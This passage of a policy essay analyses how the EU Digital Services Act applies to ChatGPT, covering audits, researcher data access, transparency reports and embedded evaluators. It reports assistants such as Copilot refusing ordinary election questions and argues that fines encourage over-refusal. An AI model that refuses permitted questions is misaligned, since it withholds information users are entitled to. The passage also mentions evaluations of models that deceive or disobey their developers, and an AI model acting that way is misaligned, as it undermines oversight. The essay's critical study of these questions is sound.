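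A developer could publish aggregate figures without exposing anyone, such as how many names it blocks, how many requests came from private individuals and how many from officials, and how often it corrected an answer instead. OpenAI does not appear to have published such figures. They would be useful because the names known to have been blocked include an elected mayor and a serving regulator. Google has refused most delisting requests from officials and politicians, and those it granted affected only searches for their names. ChatGPT's filter blocked every answer that mentioned Hood, including any about his work as mayor.

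## ChatGPT regulated as a search engine in the European Union

The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms and search engines, puts its strictest duties on the largest services. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission added ChatGPT to that group as a "very large online search engine". Microsoft's Copilot already came under the Act as part of Bing, but ChatGPT is the first AI assistant the Commission has designated on its own. The threshold is an average of 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI had declared 159.1 million, up from 120.4 million six months earlier. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

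### Which part of ChatGPT the law covers

The 159.1 million people had used ChatGPT's search function, but many conversations never involve a search. Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* quotes the Commission's reasoning that ChatGPT is a "hybrid service" because it can search the web when answering a prompt. OpenAI accepted the designation for what it calls "ChatGPT search", according to PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Faces Greater Regulatory Oversight by EU*.

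Politico reported that the decision does not cover most conversations. For example, Stan (2026) writes in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* that the Act should apply when ChatGPT looks up the candidates in an election, but perhaps not when it discusses with a user which of them to vote for.

Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, think the chat function may be one of the search engine's "related systems", whose risks the Digital Services Act requires OpenAI to assess. The Commission has also claimed the power to investigate related systems. But it has limited a designation to part of a product before, when it designated Snapchat's social network and not its messaging service.

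Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) points out in *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part* that ChatGPT decides when to search. Suppose two people ask about the same protest march. ChatGPT searches the web for one and answers the other from its weights, and both answers leave out the government's ban. On the narrow reading, only the first answer falls under the Act, even if the same post-training caused both omissions. *EU lawmakers quiz commission over ChatGPT designation under platform rulebook* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that members of the European Parliament asked the Commission in December 2025 whether search and conversation were one service and, if not, what gaps would follow. The August announcement did not settle this.

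### Whether a written answer is a search result

The Act defines a search engine as an intermediary service that lets people search "in principle, all websites" and returns results "in any format". Before the decision, Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argued that a written summary is one such format. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, added that a search engine does not have to reach every page, since Google indexes only a fraction of the web. They also cited the preamble to the EU's AI Act, which describes a search engine being provided through a chatbot that searches websites and combines what it finds into a single output. This is strong evidence that EU legislators expected the definition to cover such systems.

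Lorente and Gardhouse would also include answers written without a search. They argue that training resembles indexing because both turn the web into something people can query. This argument is weaker because a model usually cannot trace a fact to its source. An index keeps the address of every page, which lets outsiders count the removals from search engines.

Opponents focused on the word "intermediary". Szczepanski (2026) objected in *ChatGPT under the DSA* that legislators designed the Act for third-party content circulating in public, and that it could now be used to supervise private conversations. Legal scholars had earlier argued that a chatbot cannot be a hosting service, which stores material for its users, because the model writes the text. Lorente and Gardhouse reply that ChatGPT does store prompts and custom GPTs, which are versions of the assistant that users set up and share.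 That is true, but ChatGPT's own answers are still not third-party content.

OpenAI did not contest ChatGPT's designation as a search engine, so no court has had to choose between these arguments. Amazon and Zalando, an online fashion shop, have challenged their own designations, and another AI developer could do the same. The designation does not settle who is liable for a false answer. The Munich court treated Google's AI Overview as Google's own statement. A company could have duties as an intermediary under the Act even if a defamation court treats it as an author.

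### What the risk assessment and the audit could reveal

OpenAI will have to assess, at least once a year, the risks its search engine poses to elections, public security, minors and fundamental rights, and take measures to reduce those risks. Those rights include the freedom to receive information, so if ChatGPT regularly left out the ban on a march, the omission would belong in the assessment.

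Earlier assessments give little reason to expect such detail. Çetin and colleagues found that Google had sent the Commission a separate assessment of AI Overviews but had not published it. Google's public report for 2024 discussed generative AI at length without naming AI Overviews or Gemini. Microsoft's report on Bing gave more detail about its methods, which included filters and blocklists, but knowing that a blocklist exists doesn't tell readers what is on it. A similar disclosure from OpenAI would not have revealed that ChatGPT could not print Brian Hood's name.

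The Commission designated the first group of services, including Bing, in April 2023, and those services published their assessments and audits at the end of 2024. On the same timetable, OpenAI would publish its own in spring 2028.

OpenAI must also pay an independent auditor of its choice to check its compliance every year. In the first round, the accountancy firms KPMG, Deloitte and EY did almost all of the audits, often for companies they already had business with, according to Tech Policy Press' *5 things to know about the Digital Services Act’s first risk assessments*. EY audited Google Search. Deloitte's *Independent Accountant’s Report* (2024) states that Microsoft hired the firm to examine Microsoft's own assertion that Bing complied.

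Gjorgjiev (2026) reports that every audit in 2024 except Wikipedia's included negative conclusions, so Google Search and Bing each failed at least one obligation. In 2025, the auditors gave 19 services a negative opinion. The only exceptions among the published reports were Snapchat and the pornography site Stripchat, so Google Search and Bing must have fallen short again.

The failures were narrower than this suggests, evidently because one failed obligation is enough for a negative result overall. KPMG (2026), itself one of the auditors, reports that 11% of opinions across all services and obligations were negative in the first round and 6% in the second. The obligations to assess and reduce risks matter most for withheld answers. DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement* (2025) shows that only X received a negative opinion on those in the first round.

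An audit tests whether a company met its obligations, not what its assistant leaves out. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) notes that the platforms themselves supplied some of the benchmarks for compliance. Suppose OpenAI commits to testing ChatGPT on 500 questions before each national election. An auditor can confirm that it ran the tests, but if none of the questions concerns the banned march, OpenAI can pass even though ChatGPT omits the ban from every answer.

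### What researchers could ask for

Academics and other outside researchers will gain the right to request internal data from OpenAI once a national regulator has vetted them. They can use it to study risks to the EU or to check whether the company's countermeasures work. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch is already using this right to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews take readers away from news sites, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine.

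Data access for vetted researchers is the most promising of the new duties for detecting omissions, because researchers choose the question. When Copilot declined far more election prompts in English than in German, outsiders could not find out why. If ChatGPT showed a similar gap, a vetted researcher could ask OpenAI for its filter settings in each language and a record of how often the filter blocked an answer. OpenAI could ask the regulator to narrow the request to protect trade secrets or security, but the regulator would decide. The research must concern risks within the EU, so a study of a restriction that applied only to users in Abu Dhabi would probably not qualify.

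The second right lets researchers access data that is publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface, without being vetted. On a social network, this means public posts. ChatGPT's answers are private and generated only on request, so it is unclear how much data the right covers. The right would be most valuable if it protected researchers who use software to ask the same question hundreds of times.

### Reports and reasons for removal

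Twice a year, OpenAI must publish figures on its content moderation and on the removal orders it received from authorities in EU countries. Google and others have long published such totals voluntarily. The legal duty does not cover orders from other governments, so OpenAI could leave out an order from Turkey or the United Arab Emirates.

Microsoft has already read the duty even more narrowly. In its February 2025 report on Bing, it argued that its search and AI features generally do not perform "content moderation" as the Act defines it, because users do not supply the results or answers and Bing does not host them. Microsoft still described its filters. OpenAI could use the same argument to report that it moderated no answers, even if its filters had blocked many.

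Several other duties bind hosts and online platforms but not search engines as such:

| Duty | Search engine with over 45 million EU users | Host or platform |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk assessment, audit and data for researchers | Yes | Only platforms with over 45 million EU users |
| Totals of removal orders from EU authorities | Yes | Yes, except small companies |
| A way for anyone to report illegal content | No | Yes |
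| Reasons for a removal, sent to whoever supplied the content | No | Yes |
| An internal system for appeals | No | Platforms, except small ones |

Lorente and Gardhouse argue that search engines are also hosts, which would extend some of these duties to them, but legal scholars have not agreed on this. Even if OpenAI had to give reasons, it would owe them to the person who supplied the material, such as the creator of a custom GPT that it took down. A user who reads an incomplete answer has supplied only the question, so OpenAI would not owe them an explanation.

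Çetin and colleagues suggest giving people a formal way to report illegal or harmful answers from ChatGPT. This would help people like Holmen, whom ChatGPT falsely called a murderer. It would also lead to more requests to withhold information, and the public would need a record of those too.

### Evaluators inside the companies

AI developers have begun to give some outsiders closer access than the Act requires, though they do so by contract. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had received access similar to its own staff's. It compared them to examiners who work inside a bank. The following month, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Transluce, Goodfire and the safety lab Apollo Research.

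| | Vetted researchers under the Act | METR at Anthropic | Embedded assessors at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who admits them | A regulator | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Who may publish | The researchers, who must publish their results | METR, with no veto for Anthropic | The assessors |
| What the company can hold back | Data that the regulator agrees to exclude | Narrow redactions | Confidential information; it can also request delays |

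Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. Neither company appears to have asked any of these groups to look for government-ordered restrictions. Much of their work concerns dangerous abilities and models that deceive or disobey their developers, but a model that omits a massacre because it was instructed to is doing what its developer wants.

An evaluator with an employee's access might still come across such an instruction. At Anthropic, METR could probably report it in some form. OpenAI's assessors work within an agreed scope, so they might need the company's consent to investigate it. OpenAI could also treat the terms of a government contract as confidential. These arrangements last only as long as the companies want them to, while OpenAI cannot avoid the Act without leaving the EU or losing most of its users there.

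### Whether the Act encourages companies to withhold more

The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue for breaking the Digital Services Act. The case for a fine is clearer when a chatbot gives the wrong election date than when it declines to discuss the election, because a refusal contains no false statement. Wu's theory of collateral censorship therefore predicts that OpenAI will make ChatGPT refuse too many questions.

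Copilot's behaviour in 2024 fits this prediction. In March, the Commission asked Microsoft, Google and other companies how they were managing the risks of generative AI to elections, and it issued guidelines that spring. By May 9, Microsoft had switched on Copilot's election filter. But pressure from the Commission can be only part of the explanation. Çetin and colleagues link the refusals in Copilot and Gemini to a public backlash over false answers, and Google also restricted Gemini's election answers in India and the United States, where the Act does not apply.

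Defenders of the Act can reply that it requires companies to keep their countermeasures proportionate and to consider their effect on fundamental rights. A company whose assistant refuses every question about an election has restricted access to information and should have to justify that in its risk assessment. This is a sound reading of the law, but it will reassure users only if the Commission pursues unnecessary refusals as readily as false answers. The Commission does not appear to have brought a case against any assistant over unnecessary refusals.

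The Commission is also a political body, and Verfassungsblog calls its role in enforcing the Act the central weakness of the EU's position. The United States has imposed visa bans on Europeans involved in regulating technology, including the former commissioner Thierry Breton, and the Commission could go easier on American companies to avoid further retaliation. Even without such pressure, investigations typically take 18 to 24 months. If the Commission had opened one the day Microsoft blocked Copilot's election answers, it would have reached a decision in November 2025 at the earliest, about 17 months after the vote.
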